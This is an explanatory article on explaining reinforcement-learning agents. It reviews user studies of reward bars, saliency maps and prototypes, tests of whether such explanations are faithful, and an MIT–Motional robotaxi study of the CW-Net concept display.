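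The bars did help some people notice a real fault in the agent's predictions. The agent had learned with decomposed SARSA, whose values account for random exploration. It sometimes attacked its allies at random during training, so it predicted large penalties for harming them even when it was attacking an enemy. Once trained, it seemed to attack allies only when it had no other option. Only eight people pointed out these exaggerated penalties, and all eight had seen the bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

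The tutorial may account for some of the advantage in the descriptions. One of the four basic ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial had introduced the bars as predictions of that score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars, and some of them may have been repeating what they had learned in the tutorial.

Better descriptions did not bring generally better predictions, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. The effect of the explanations depended on the situation:

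- At four decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.
- At three others, people who saw both explanations did worst and people who saw neither did best. In one of these cases, the agent attacked the weakest enemy. People without explanations guessed this simple rule, while some of those with both tried to weigh everything they had seen.
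- At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and everyone who saw only bars got one of these decisions wrong.
- At one decision, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally. Most people got this wrong, but 68 per cent of those who got it right had seen the bars.

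These patterns are suggestions for further study. Anderson and colleagues examined them by reading the reasons people gave, and with 14 decisions and four groups, each group is likely to do best on at least one decision by chance.

### The cost in mental effort

The combination of bars and maps produced the best descriptions but was also the most tiring. At every decision, seeing both added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. Although most decisions had an eight-minute limit, people who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

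*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) is a longer account of the same experiment. It adds results from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers six aspects of workload, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who used the combined explanation reported a disproportionately high workload.

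A safety driver probably couldn't use such a display on the road, if only because it takes too long to read. The small car makes ten decisions a second, and people in this experiment sometimes needed more than eight minutes for one. Showing bars and maps together seems better suited to an engineer reviewing a recording.

### Judging an agent's priorities

Predicting a single action is difficult because the action depends on the details of the situation. Two later sets of experiments tested whether people could answer a more general question about which rewards an agent prioritizes.

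Septon and colleagues recruited people online and kept 127 for a highway-driving study and 159 for a Pac-Man study. They trained several agents with different rewards. For example, one car got the most reward for speed and another for staying in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it had no preference. They earned a bonus for correct answers.

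The researchers varied which moments of the agent's play people saw and how those moments were shown. Half the conditions used moments picked at random, and the other half used HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks moments in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the Q-value. Half the conditions showed the moments as short videos, and the other half showed them as still images with component bars.

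Bars improved the answers in both games, whichever way the program had picked the moments. The p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway and below 0.001 for Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS helped on its own only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall. It may have helped when two priorities were close. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people judged this pair as follows:

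| What people saw | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 18% | 3–33% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments, video | 26% | 10–42% |
| Random moments, images with bars | 44% | 34–54% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments, images with bars | 55% | 41–69% |

The intervals for the two groups that saw bars overlap a good deal, so the extra benefit of HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain. Even the best group was wrong almost half the time. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which tests a different kind of explanation on similar questions, reports that people who saw component bars in the experiments by Septon and colleagues reached about 60 per cent of the maximum score. Guessing among three answers would give about 33 per cent.

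This is good evidence that lay people can read component bars, but the task favours the bars. Participants had to identify which reward the agent puts first, and the bars show the predicted rewards side by side. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. In Pac-Man, a small reward can dominate because the maze contains so many ordinary pills, so the researchers worked out each agent's priorities from its Q-values and actions. People who saw the bars therefore saw some of the same numbers that the researchers had used to decide which answers were correct. The highway result is weaker but more convincing, because the designers had set those agents' priorities directly.

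Amitai and colleagues used a similar task to test COViz, which shows videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action. Participants ranked the priorities of three highway agents. Combining the videos with component bars worked significantly better, in the statistical sense, than either alone in both studies.

Combining two explanations helped here but overwhelmed people in the strategy game, possibly because the COViz video and the bars are about the same two actions, so the video shows what the numbers refer to. Saliency maps explain something different from the bars, and each component bar in the strategy game had its own set of maps. Amitai and colleagues also showed only four moments, because showing more in pilot studies had made the experiment longer and more mentally demanding. However, their participants had to judge general priorities and might still have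 struggled to predict single actions.

### Expecting a failure

A safety driver benefits more from knowing when an agent will fail than from knowing its priorities, and the prototype studies have concentrated on predicting failure. In a 2023 user study, Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net gave people better-calibrated trust and better task performance than either a black-box agent or standard explanations of one. According to Vamshi and Yang, the benefit was that people had an accurate idea of the agent's behaviour, which let them predict both its successes and its failures.

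Vamshi and Yang ran a study in 2026 to see whether automatically chosen prototypes have the same benefit. They recruited two groups of 25 people and showed them 20 scenes from Car Racing. Ten came from the standard game, where the car drove safely, and ten from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, where the car failed. For each scene, people rated on a five-point scale how likely the car was to drive safely.

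One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from "millions of simulations" to finish the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. The two groups rated the car's safety similarly in familiar scenes. In unfamiliar scenes, the prototype group gave lower ratings, which were closer to what happened, while the other group tended to overestimate safety.

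The prototypes lowered trust only where the car was about to fail, which is how calibrated trust should look. But the paper shows the ratings as plots and reports no significance test. With only 25 people in each group, chance could account for some of the difference.

The choice of scenes is a bigger problem. The car drove safely in every familiar scene and failed in every unfamiliar one, so a person could do well by expecting failure whenever a scene looked unlike the prototypes. This rule would be valuable if prototypes taught it to safety drivers, but it would also make people distrust a car that handles a new type of road well, and it would not help them predict a failure on an ordinary bend. To show whether people had learned anything more specific, the experiment would need unfamiliar scenes in which the car succeeds and familiar scenes in which it fails.

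The comparison group also read a sentence mentioning "millions of simulations", which may have encouraged trust. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same description and show the comparison group a few randomly chosen pictures of the track. If those pictures had the same effect as the prototypes, the benefit would come from knowing what the training track looked like, and choosing the prototypes carefully would add little.

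### Identifying what an agent is trying to do

Most experiments compare one explanation method with no explanation, or with a variant of itself. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on the same task. It used four Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's decision and were asked to identify that agent's goal.

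One explanation was a video from the agent's training that showed a similar moment and what the agent did next. Another used text and a chart to describe the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third described the agent's next action in words, and the fourth was a saliency map. Each of the 100 online participants answered four questions for each method, which makes 400 answers per method, and about 100 of those would be right by guessing.

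| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar training moment | 213 | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards by time step | 140 | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 115 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 91 | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing for every goal only with the video. Their accuracy with it ranged from about 40 per cent for the agent that ate dots to 69 per cent for the one that hunted energy pills and ghosts. With the list of expected rewards, people also did better than guessing overall, but about 25 of their 40 extra correct answers were for the agent that was trying to die. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents.

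This study comes closest to comparing prototypes with reward decomposition, but it did not really test either. The video explanation that performed best compares the present state with a past one, as prototype methods do. But it retrieves a new example for each state instead of using a small fixed set, and it also shows the agent's later behaviour, whereas a prototype is usually a still picture. Some of the video's success may come simply from watching the agent play, and the study had no group that watched an ordinary recording.

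The losing list split the expected reward by time, without naming where the reward came from. A list with named components would probably have won easily, because a bar labelled "dots" reveals the goal of an agent that is rewarded only for eating dots. The same labels would be much less helpful for predicting whether the agent will turn left.

### Feeling informed and being right

Participants in the goal study were often confident when they were wrong. Those shown saliency maps said they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24 per cent of those answers were correct. Those who read a description of the next action got 21 per cent of their very confident answers right and 29 per cent of their unconfident ones, although each figure is based on fewer than 50 answers.

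Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video. Accuracy rose from 31 per cent for unconfident answers to 60 per cent for very confident ones, so two in five very confident answers were still wrong.

People's overall ratings were no better a guide to which explanation to use. They rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the description of the next action, but gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the video. The list of expected rewards was rated lowest for confidence, ease and understanding, but came second in accuracy.

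Other experiments also found that explanations can help people without satisfying them. In the studies by Septon and colleagues, component bars improved people's answers but did not make them more satisfied or confident than the videos did. The explanations in *GANterfactual-RL* helped participants understand the agents' strategies, but participants were not satisfied with them. A developer who chose explanations by customer survey could therefore discard a useful display and keep one that only feels helpful.

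### From games to the people who need explanations

All of these experiments used a game or a simple simulation, where people can see most of what matters on one screen. The strategy game had four possible targets, and the highway cars had five possible actions. Real streets have many more objects, and failures there are rarer and more varied. The online studies of CW-Net, a related method for self-driving cars, used real driving situations, and MIT News reports a significant improvement for participants who saw its explanations.

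The participants were mostly students or paid online volunteers, so their results may not apply to engineers. An engineer who trained the agent already knows what its reward components mean and can study a bar chart for an hour. Towers and colleagues found that previous knowledge of AI did not predict how well people identified the goals, but their sample probably included few people who build agents for a living. Engineers might learn more from the charts than students did, or they might learn little because they already know most of what the charts show.

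No published experiment in this group has compared component bars with prototypes for the same agent and questions, with different people seeing each. The small car would be a suitable subject for one. Researchers could record scenes from one trained car, including failures on familiar roads and successes on unfamiliar ones. One group would see component bars, another prototypes, and a third both, while a fourth would watch ordinary recordings for the same amount of time. Everyone would then watch new scenes and decide when to take over.

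The researchers would also need to include failures with different causes, because bars are better suited to revealing wrong priorities and prototypes to revealing wrong groupings. An experiment with only one kind of failure would mostly measure which explanation suits that kind of failure.

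## Do the explanations describe what the agent actually computes?

An explanation can help people predict an agent's behavior and still be false. For example, someone who believes the small car brakes for the white stripes of a crossing can predict when it will stop but be wrong about why. User studies therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful. Researchers have to compare the explanation with what the agent computes, and the result depends a good deal on how the agent picks its actions.

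### When the critic is wrong

Suppose the small car approaches a parked van. Its network predicts a collision value of −20 for keeping speed, but in repeated simulations the car always passes the van safely, so the true value is about 0. The bars show the car braking to avoid a collision, even though a collision was unlikely.

Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that an explanation should use the agent's predictions because its preferences are based on them. This is right for a drQ agent, since the −20 is part of the total that decides the action and is therefore one of the causes of the braking. The bars accurately show how the agent decided, even though the −20 is wrong about the road. An engineer looking for the fault needs to see the wrong number, while a passenger might mistake it for a real danger.

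The argument works better for the total than for the separate bars. If the network overestimates progress by 3 points and underestimates the collision value by 3, the total is still correct and the car acts as it should. The agent did add those two numbers, but any other pair with the same sum would have led to the same action, so watching the car would never reveal the errors. To find them, an engineer would have to simulate the returns for each component and compare them with the bars.

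### When the actor chooses

In an actor-critic agent, the critic affects the action only through training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" and warns that a wrong critic may push the actor in the wrong direction.

The two networks can also disagree. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, measure the disagreement in a state s as:

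gap = max Q(s, a) − Q(s, actor's action)

The maximum runs over all possible actions, so the gap is zero only if the actor picks an action with the highest critic value. Training moves the actor's output in small steps towards higher values. If low-value actions lie between two peaks in value, the actor can get stuck on the lower peak. Jain and colleagues found this in a pendulum-balancing task where some ranges of action were off limits. An actor trained with TD3, a standard actor-critic method, settled on one peak although another had a higher value under the final critic.

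A more accurate critic does not necessarily lead the actor to the best action. *AFU* (2024) describes a simple task in which the critic of soft actor-critic came very close to the true values within 20,000 training steps, but the actor still settled on a suboptimal action.

In the small car, the critic might give 118 to braking hard, 115 to accelerating past the crossing before the pedestrian reaches it, and 90 to coasting. An actor that has learned to accelerate would have to pass through coasting to reach braking, so it keeps accelerating. The RDX for accelerating over braking then adds up to −3, from which the engineer can see that the critic's values do not account for the action. The RDX for accelerating over coasting adds up to +25, so the engineer would see no such problem, even though the actor did not compare the actions' values when it acted. The same bars would appear if it had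 learned to accelerate for some other reason.

Some designs bring the two networks closer together. Jain and colleagues train several actors, let each propose an action, and have the critic pick the proposal with the highest Q-value. If that critic had component values, the bars could explain why one proposal beat the others, though not why the actors made those proposals. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) uses the same set of weights in both networks:

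Q(s, a, g) = Σ_k G_k(s, g) · φ_k(s, a)

action = Σ_k G_k(s, g) · Y_k(s)

Here g is the agent's goal, φ_k is a learned part of the value, Y_k is a learned part of the action, and G_k is the weight they share. Setting G_3 to zero would remove part 3 from both the value and the action. Sharing the weights ties the critic more closely to what the agent does, but the parts are not named rewards, so a large G_3 would not mean that the agent was avoiding collisions.

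### The same agent with different bars

Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the single shaping term in the usual Lunar Lander reward into four. Both versions are reasonable and give the agent the same total reward, but they produce different bar charts.

The choice matters more when a quantity could belong to either of two components. Let f(s, a) be some part of the reward that a designer moves from component B to component A:

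new R_A = R_A + f

new R_B = R_B − f

The total reward is the same, and so are the Q-values, the best policy and the agent's behaviour. To see what happens to the bars, let F(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of f after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The component values change by F, so the differences between actions a₁ and a₂ become:

new Δ_A = Δ_A + F(s, a₁) − F(s, a₂)

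new Δ_B = Δ_B − F(s, a₁) + F(s, a₂)

Recall the van that pulls out ahead of the small car, where braking beat keeping speed by 3 points. Suppose the collision component includes a penalty for passing very close to another vehicle, worth −1 in total after braking and −4 after keeping speed. Near misses frighten passengers, so a second designer counts the same penalty as comfort. The comfort difference shifts by −1 − (−4) = +3:

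| Component | Near misses count as collision | Near misses count as comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | +5 | +2 |
| Lane-keeping | +4 | +4 |
| Fuel | +1 | +1 |
| Comfort | −3 | 0 |
| Progress | −4 | −4 |
| Total | +3 | +3 |

From one chart, the engineer would conclude that the car brakes mainly to avoid a collision and gives up some comfort; from the other, that it brakes mainly to stay in its lane and that comfort is irrelevant. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so observing it could not show which chart is right.

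The change cancels out whenever F is equal for the two actions. If the designer moves a constant 0.1 points per step and the car drives forever, F is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 after either action, and every RDX stays the same. But a crash ends the trip, so F can differ between the actions even when the amount moved per step is constant. If keeping speed brings a 10 per cent chance of a crash after 30 steps, F is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2.6, or about 9.3, while braking safely still gives 10. The bars then shift by about 0.7 points.

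A transfer f never affects a comparison between actions if it is the discounted change in some number Φ(s) assigned to each state, such as the car's closeness to its destination, so that f = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In the sum F, each later value of Φ is added once and subtracted once. This leaves only −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. (This assumes that Φ is bounded and is zero once an episode has ended.) Averaged over the possible next states, every transfer that never affects a comparison has this form. If F is the same for all actions in every state, it can be written as G(s). The average of f must then equal G(s) minus the discounted average of G(s′), which is the same formula with Φ = −G.

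The best remedy is to define each component before training. If "collision" means only physical contact with another road user, a given policy has one correct collision value, which an engineer can check in simulation. This makes the bars meaningful, but which one is tallest still depends on the definitions, so a claim like "this car cares most about collisions" should include the definition of a collision. For an agent that is already trained, an engineer could also use the method behind CrystalBox to estimate the bars under both definitions and rely only on conclusions that hold under both.

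### What the bars leave out

Even accurate, clearly defined reward bars do not show what in the scene led to each prediction. Anderson and colleagues therefore calculated a separate saliency map for each bar. If the map for the collision bar highlights the van, the engineer can test whether the van affected the prediction by removing it and recalculating the bar.

### What counts as similar

Prototype explanations refer to scenes, but the network determines which scenes count as similar. Although PW-Net's final sum is easy to check, the similarity scores in it depend on an encoder that nobody can interpret. *This looks like what?* points out that a high score does not show whether two images match in colour, shape, both or neither.

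Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether the bird classifier ProtoPNet measures similarity in a way that agrees with human judgment. They took photographs in which the network correctly matched a head prototype to the bird's head, then adjusted the pixels to move the match. They changed each pixel by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, which was too little for people to see. In their examples, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach or another odd place, with a high similarity score. It still classified the species correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanation no longer made sense.

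This noise was designed to fool the network, and Hoffmann and colleagues agree that such weaknesses are well known. Their other experiment used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint marks. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained the network on all 200. When they showed it an uncompressed test photograph of one of those 100 species, the similarity to its best prototype dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked much alike to people. The network had learned to use the compression marks, but the explanation showed only a picture of a bird and didn't reveal this.

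This could easily happen in a car. If most of the recorded pedestrians came from an older camera, the network might partly be recognising the camera. The explanation would show a pedestrian and a high score, and the engineer would have no reason to suspect a problem until the company changed cameras. Training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

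*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured the mismatch without altering any images. For each study, 50 people recruited online rated how similar the matched parts of bird photographs were. Their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the scores from ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and no significant correlation with those from ProtoPNet. People were also too easily convinced by ProtoPNet's explanations, accepting 73 per cent of its correct predictions but also 54 per cent of its wrong ones.

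Davoodi and colleagues criticise this design because people use rating scales differently and because the study hid the network's similarity scores, which are part of the explanation. Differences in how people use the scale make the lack of correlation weaker evidence of a mismatch. Hiding the scores is less of a problem for the ratings, because people might have copied the scores if they had seen them.

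Other researchers have tried to repair the prototypes. In *Improving Prototypical Part Networks with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Netzorg, Li and Yu (2023) collected about 500 human ratings of how much prototype matches in photographs overlapped the bird, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (almost complete overlap). They trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to adjust or replace poor prototypes. The new prototypes relied less on the background. But the ratings only measured overlap, so a prototype that responded to compression marks on the bird's head could still get a 5. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a way for users to split a prototype that mixes features, such as a wing and a leg, into more consistent ones.

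Tests with people remain uncommon because they take time. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that are on average 17 per cent closer to the input image than those of the best earlier method, according to two automatic measures of visual similarity. The paper acknowledges that human judgments would be ideal. Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between automatic scores for heat maps and what people did. This is a reason for caution about relying on automatic measures, though those scores measured something other than visual similarity.

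### Matches that leave the decision open

Even if people and the network agreed about every match, the closest prototypes might not determine the action. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with a made-up classifier for two kinds of penguin. It multiplies each similarity by a weight for each species and picks the species with the higher total:

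| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Photo 1 | Photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal penguin's beak is the best match in both photographs, with a score of 8. But the classifier labels photo 1 a royal penguin, by 115 points to 47, and photo 2 an emperor penguin, by 137 points to 115. An explanation that showed only the best match would be the same for both photographs.

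Soria and colleagues therefore look for a list of prototypes that guarantees the decision. They add prototypes from the best match down and assume the worst case for the rest, much as Khan and colleagues did for planning programs in 2009. For photo 1, the beak alone is not enough because every other score could be as high as 8. Once the list includes the yellow neck, which scores 3, no remaining score can exceed 3. Royal then beats emperor by 95 points to 81 even in the worst case, so these two matches are enough to guarantee the decision.

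Real networks needed much longer lists. On six of seven image datasets, the average list had more than the ten prototypes ProtoPNet would normally show. For birds, the average was 217 when the network was right and 352 when it was wrong. A very long list may therefore be a useful warning that the network is wrong, but it is too long to read as an explanation. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to other prototype networks and similarity measures.

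A driving agent with four prototypes avoids this problem by showing all four scores. The risk is greater for ProtoX, which used 42 prototypes for Seaquest, if the display includes only the best few.

Readers also need to see each prototype's weights. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that learned to separate handwritten zeros from other digits with 99.8 per cent accuracy. One of its prototypes looked like a perfect 0, but 66 per cent of its vote went to "other digits". In a related test with all ten digits, a network with random, frozen prototypes was about as accurate as one with learned prototypes. PW-Net's fixed weights prevent this kind of mismatch, since the pedestrian example can only contribute to braking. ProtoX learns its weights, so its prototype images mean little unless the weights are shown too.

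### The wrapper and the original agent

PW-Net explains the wrapped policy rather than the original agent. In Pong, the wrapper picked the original agent's action in about 89% of states, so its explanations cannot be correct accounts of the original in the other 11%. Even where the actions match, the two may have chosen them for different reasons. This is less likely than with ProtoX because the wrapper and the original agent share an encoder, but the wrapper's projections can use features that the original last layer did not use.

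A developer can avoid the problem by deploying the wrapper. The original agent then only helps with training, so the explanation no longer needs to describe it. This is a good solution for a new car if the company tests the wrapped policy as thoroughly as any other. It does not help an investigator studying a crash that happened under the original policy, because running the wrapper on the recorded scene would only explain what the wrapped policy would have done.

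### Tests that could settle a case

The most direct way to test a claimed cause is to change it and see what happens. An engineer can change a reward component, a prototype or the scene, and each change tests something different.

**Removing a component.** In the example with the van, braking has a total of 1 and keeping speed has −2. Without their collision values of −1 and −6, the totals become 2 and 4, so a drQ car would keep its speed. This follows from the bars by arithmetic and mainly confirms that the software works as described. In an actor-critic car, deleting the collision output after training changes nothing because the actor does not use it, so the engineer has to retrain the actor without that component. MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's ideal influence as the distance between the actions of the best policies with and without it. Retraining for every component takes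 a lot of computation, so in practice they calculate how one training step would change without the component. A quicker test for a finished agent would be to continue training briefly without the collision reward and see whether the car brakes less.

At the small car's crossing, the pedestrian example contributed −2.40 to the pedal command and the clear road +0.22, so without the pedestrian example PW-Net would accelerate gently. *Beyond Patches* (2025) applies this kind of test to image classifiers by removing the most important concepts and measuring the loss of accuracy. On bird images, adding a module that extracts a few clear concepts raised this faithfulness score from 4.9 to 55.6 per cent. At 4.9 per cent, the network could evidently do almost as well without the concepts that were supposed to explain its decisions. Removing a prototype from ProtoX would change ProtoX's prediction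 but not the agent's behaviour.

**Changing the scene.** This test works for any agent, including an original policy that someone has tried to explain with a copy. In a simulator, the engineer can place pedestrians and crossings independently:

| Scene | If the car brakes for pedestrians | If it brakes for stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a crossing | Brakes | Brakes |
| Empty crossing | Drives on | Brakes |
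| Pedestrian away from a crossing | Brakes | Drives on |

The engineer should record the explanation along with the action. If the engineer removes the pedestrian and the similarity to "pedestrian about to cross" stays high, the prototype represents something else. If the similarity drops but the original agent still brakes, the explanation omits a cause of the braking. Comparing the wrapper with the original agent on the same altered scenes is a stricter test than measuring fidelity on ordinary recordings, because the alterations separate causes that usually occur together.

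Changes that should not matter are just as useful for testing an explanation. For example, compressing the image or swapping the camera should not change the prototype match. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) includes measures of this, such as how far the best match moves across an image after a small disturbance and how much its score changes. Changing one thing at a time is harder on a real road, but researchers have used a traffic cone to test an explanation on a self-driving car.

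A feature may matter even if removing it doesn't change the agent's action, because an action can have more than one sufficient cause. If the small car brakes for pedestrians and also for stripes, it will still brake when either one is removed from a scene with both, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing the car with only pedestrians, with only stripes, and on an empty road would show that both matter.

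## What did the test on a real self-driving car show?

The car in the traffic cone test was a robotaxi from Motional, a self-driving vehicle company. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from MIT and Motional gave the car a display showing explanations of its decisions as it drove. *Nature* published the study on 2 September 2026. The method, Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), grew out of PW-Net. It matches the present state to named types of scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", whereas PW-Net compares it with single example states.

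### How the car chooses where to drive

CW-Net explains the car's planner. The planner receives a description of the scene from the perception system, which has already turned the sensor data into a list of objects. It chooses a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next moments, in four steps:

1. One network proposes several candidate trajectories.
2. An encoder turns the scene into a vector of features.
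3. A second encoder combines these features with each candidate, giving a vector zᵢ for candidate i.
4. The last layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a reward, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

The planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that fits examples of good behaviour. Here, a trajectory gets a higher reward the more it resembles human driving. This reward has no separate terms for collisions or comfort, so reward decomposition would have no components to separate.

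CW-Net replaces the last layer with two new parts:

original planner: reward = R(zᵢ)

CW-Net: reward = R′(C(zᵢ))

The concept classifier C gives each candidate a score for every concept, and the new reward layer R′ calculates the reward from these scores alone. During training, C learns to match the scenario labels of recorded scenes, and R′ learns to give higher rewards to the trajectories that the original planner chose. The rest of the network stays frozen. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each labelled with several concepts.

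The dashboard shows the concept scores for the chosen trajectory as percentages, next to a map with the detected objects and the planned path.

### Why the reward does not split by concept

The percentages on the dashboard show how active each concept is, not how much it changed the reward. R′ is a network with several layers, so the effect of one concept can depend on the others. For example, "close to cyclist" might matter more when the car is also turning. If R′ were a single linear layer, each trajectory's reward would be a weighted sum of its concept scores. An engineer could then subtract one trajectory's weighted scores from another's, concept by concept, and get a list like an RDX, with concepts in place of reward components. With the multilayer R′, an engineer could still estimate each concept's share with integrated gradients, as Lin, Lam and Fern did for their Lunar Lander agent.

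A high percentage, like a large component value, may not have affected the choice. If "approaching stopped vehicle" scores 90 per cent for both braking and driving on, the choice must come from a difference in the other concepts' scores. To see that difference, the engineer also needs the scores of the rejected trajectories.

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because R′ receives only the concept scores. This is an advantage over an explanation from a separate model. However, each score is finely graded, so it can carry information that the concept's name does not cover. Two trajectories past the same cyclist might score 71 and 74 per cent for "close to cyclist", and R′ could use the difference to distinguish a smooth path from a jerky one. Researchers could test for this by rounding every score to yes or no and counting how often the planner still picks the same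 trajectory.

### Driving well with unreliable labels

The researchers first tested the planner in simulation on nuPlan, a large public driving benchmark. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. CW-Net's results were within 1 per cent of the original's on every measure.

The concept classifier did much worse. On recorded scenes outside its training data, it averaged 54 per cent accuracy, 23 per cent precision (the share of its detections that are right) and 77 per cent recall (the share of scenes with a concept that it finds). For a concept with these average figures, the classifier would find 77 of every 100 scenes with the concept and raise about 258 false alarms.

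These figures are averages from the 2024 preprint, so some concepts will be more reliable than others. Precision is also usually low for rare situations, even with a reasonably good classifier. Still, a driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" should read it as a sign that the planner is treating the scene like one with a stopped vehicle, not as proof that there is one ahead. When the road ahead is clear, this warns the driver that the car may be about to brake unnecessarily.

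The car drives as well as before even though many labels are wrong, because R′ learned from the classifier's actual scores, including the errors. The scores can therefore be wrong about the road as long as they are informative about the original planner's choices.

### Stuck beside parked cars

In each road test, a safety driver drove the car to the starting point, switched on self-driving mode and took over if the car did something unsafe. An engineer and a researcher rode along.

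At one spot, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on, the probability fell and the car drove off.

This is the weakest of the three published cases. The robotaxi ran a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier worked alongside the original reward layer instead of feeding into a new one, so the concept score could not have caused the stop. The score showed that the planner's features contained something associated with nearby vehicles, which the original reward layer may or may not have used. Moving the robotaxi may also have changed its position relative to the zone. It would have been a cleaner test to drive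 the parked cars away and leave the robotaxi where it was.

### Braking for a vehicle that was not there

In another place, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. But the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was ahead.

When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place. To compare the two runs, they aligned the curves in time and measured the remaining distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept's probability and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 between randomly chosen events.

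This rules out the cone as the reason for the second stop, and almost certainly for the first. It is less direct evidence that the phantom vehicle was the reason, because the concept score hardly changed between the runs. Kenny and colleagues also found that across their tests, the car tended to slow down when this concept's score rose above 50 per cent. But the displayed score is for the chosen trajectory, and cars usually brake behind a stopped vehicle, so a plan to brake might raise the score by itself. The concept would then partly describe the braking instead of explaining it.

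Engineers could check this on the recorded scene without returning to the track. If trajectories in which the car drives on also have high scores for "approaching stopped vehicle", the scene is the cause. The engineers could then lower those scores by hand and see whether the planner still chooses to brake.

The display also did not show what in the scene looked like a stopped vehicle. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who co-led the study, writes that the explanation helped the researchers predict and eventually resolve the fault, but does not describe the repair. Tomov also writes that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. Those gaps made it a good subject for explanations, but its faults are not evidence about Motional's current cars.

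### The cyclist the planner ignored

The third case is the most important for safety. The driver repeatedly approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving mode at a speed that felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent throughout. Anyone who saw only the stops would have assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account.

The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the person. The car stopped only because built-in safety rules overruled the planner.

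In the cyclist case, rules outside CW-Net caused the braking, which contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The display was useful here because it didn't explain the braking, but the driver had to notice that the explanation was missing. Noticing this is harder than reading a warning, particularly for a passenger who doesn't know which concepts to expect.

A low reading also has several possible causes. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner may have had too few training scenes with cyclists, or that a training technique meant to help with rare concepts had failed. Their analysis of the tests points instead to the missing input, which more training scenes would not fix. The classifier may also miss a cyclist that the planner's features represent. The display gave the driver a good reason to slow down, but the engineers still had to examine the planner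 to find the fault.

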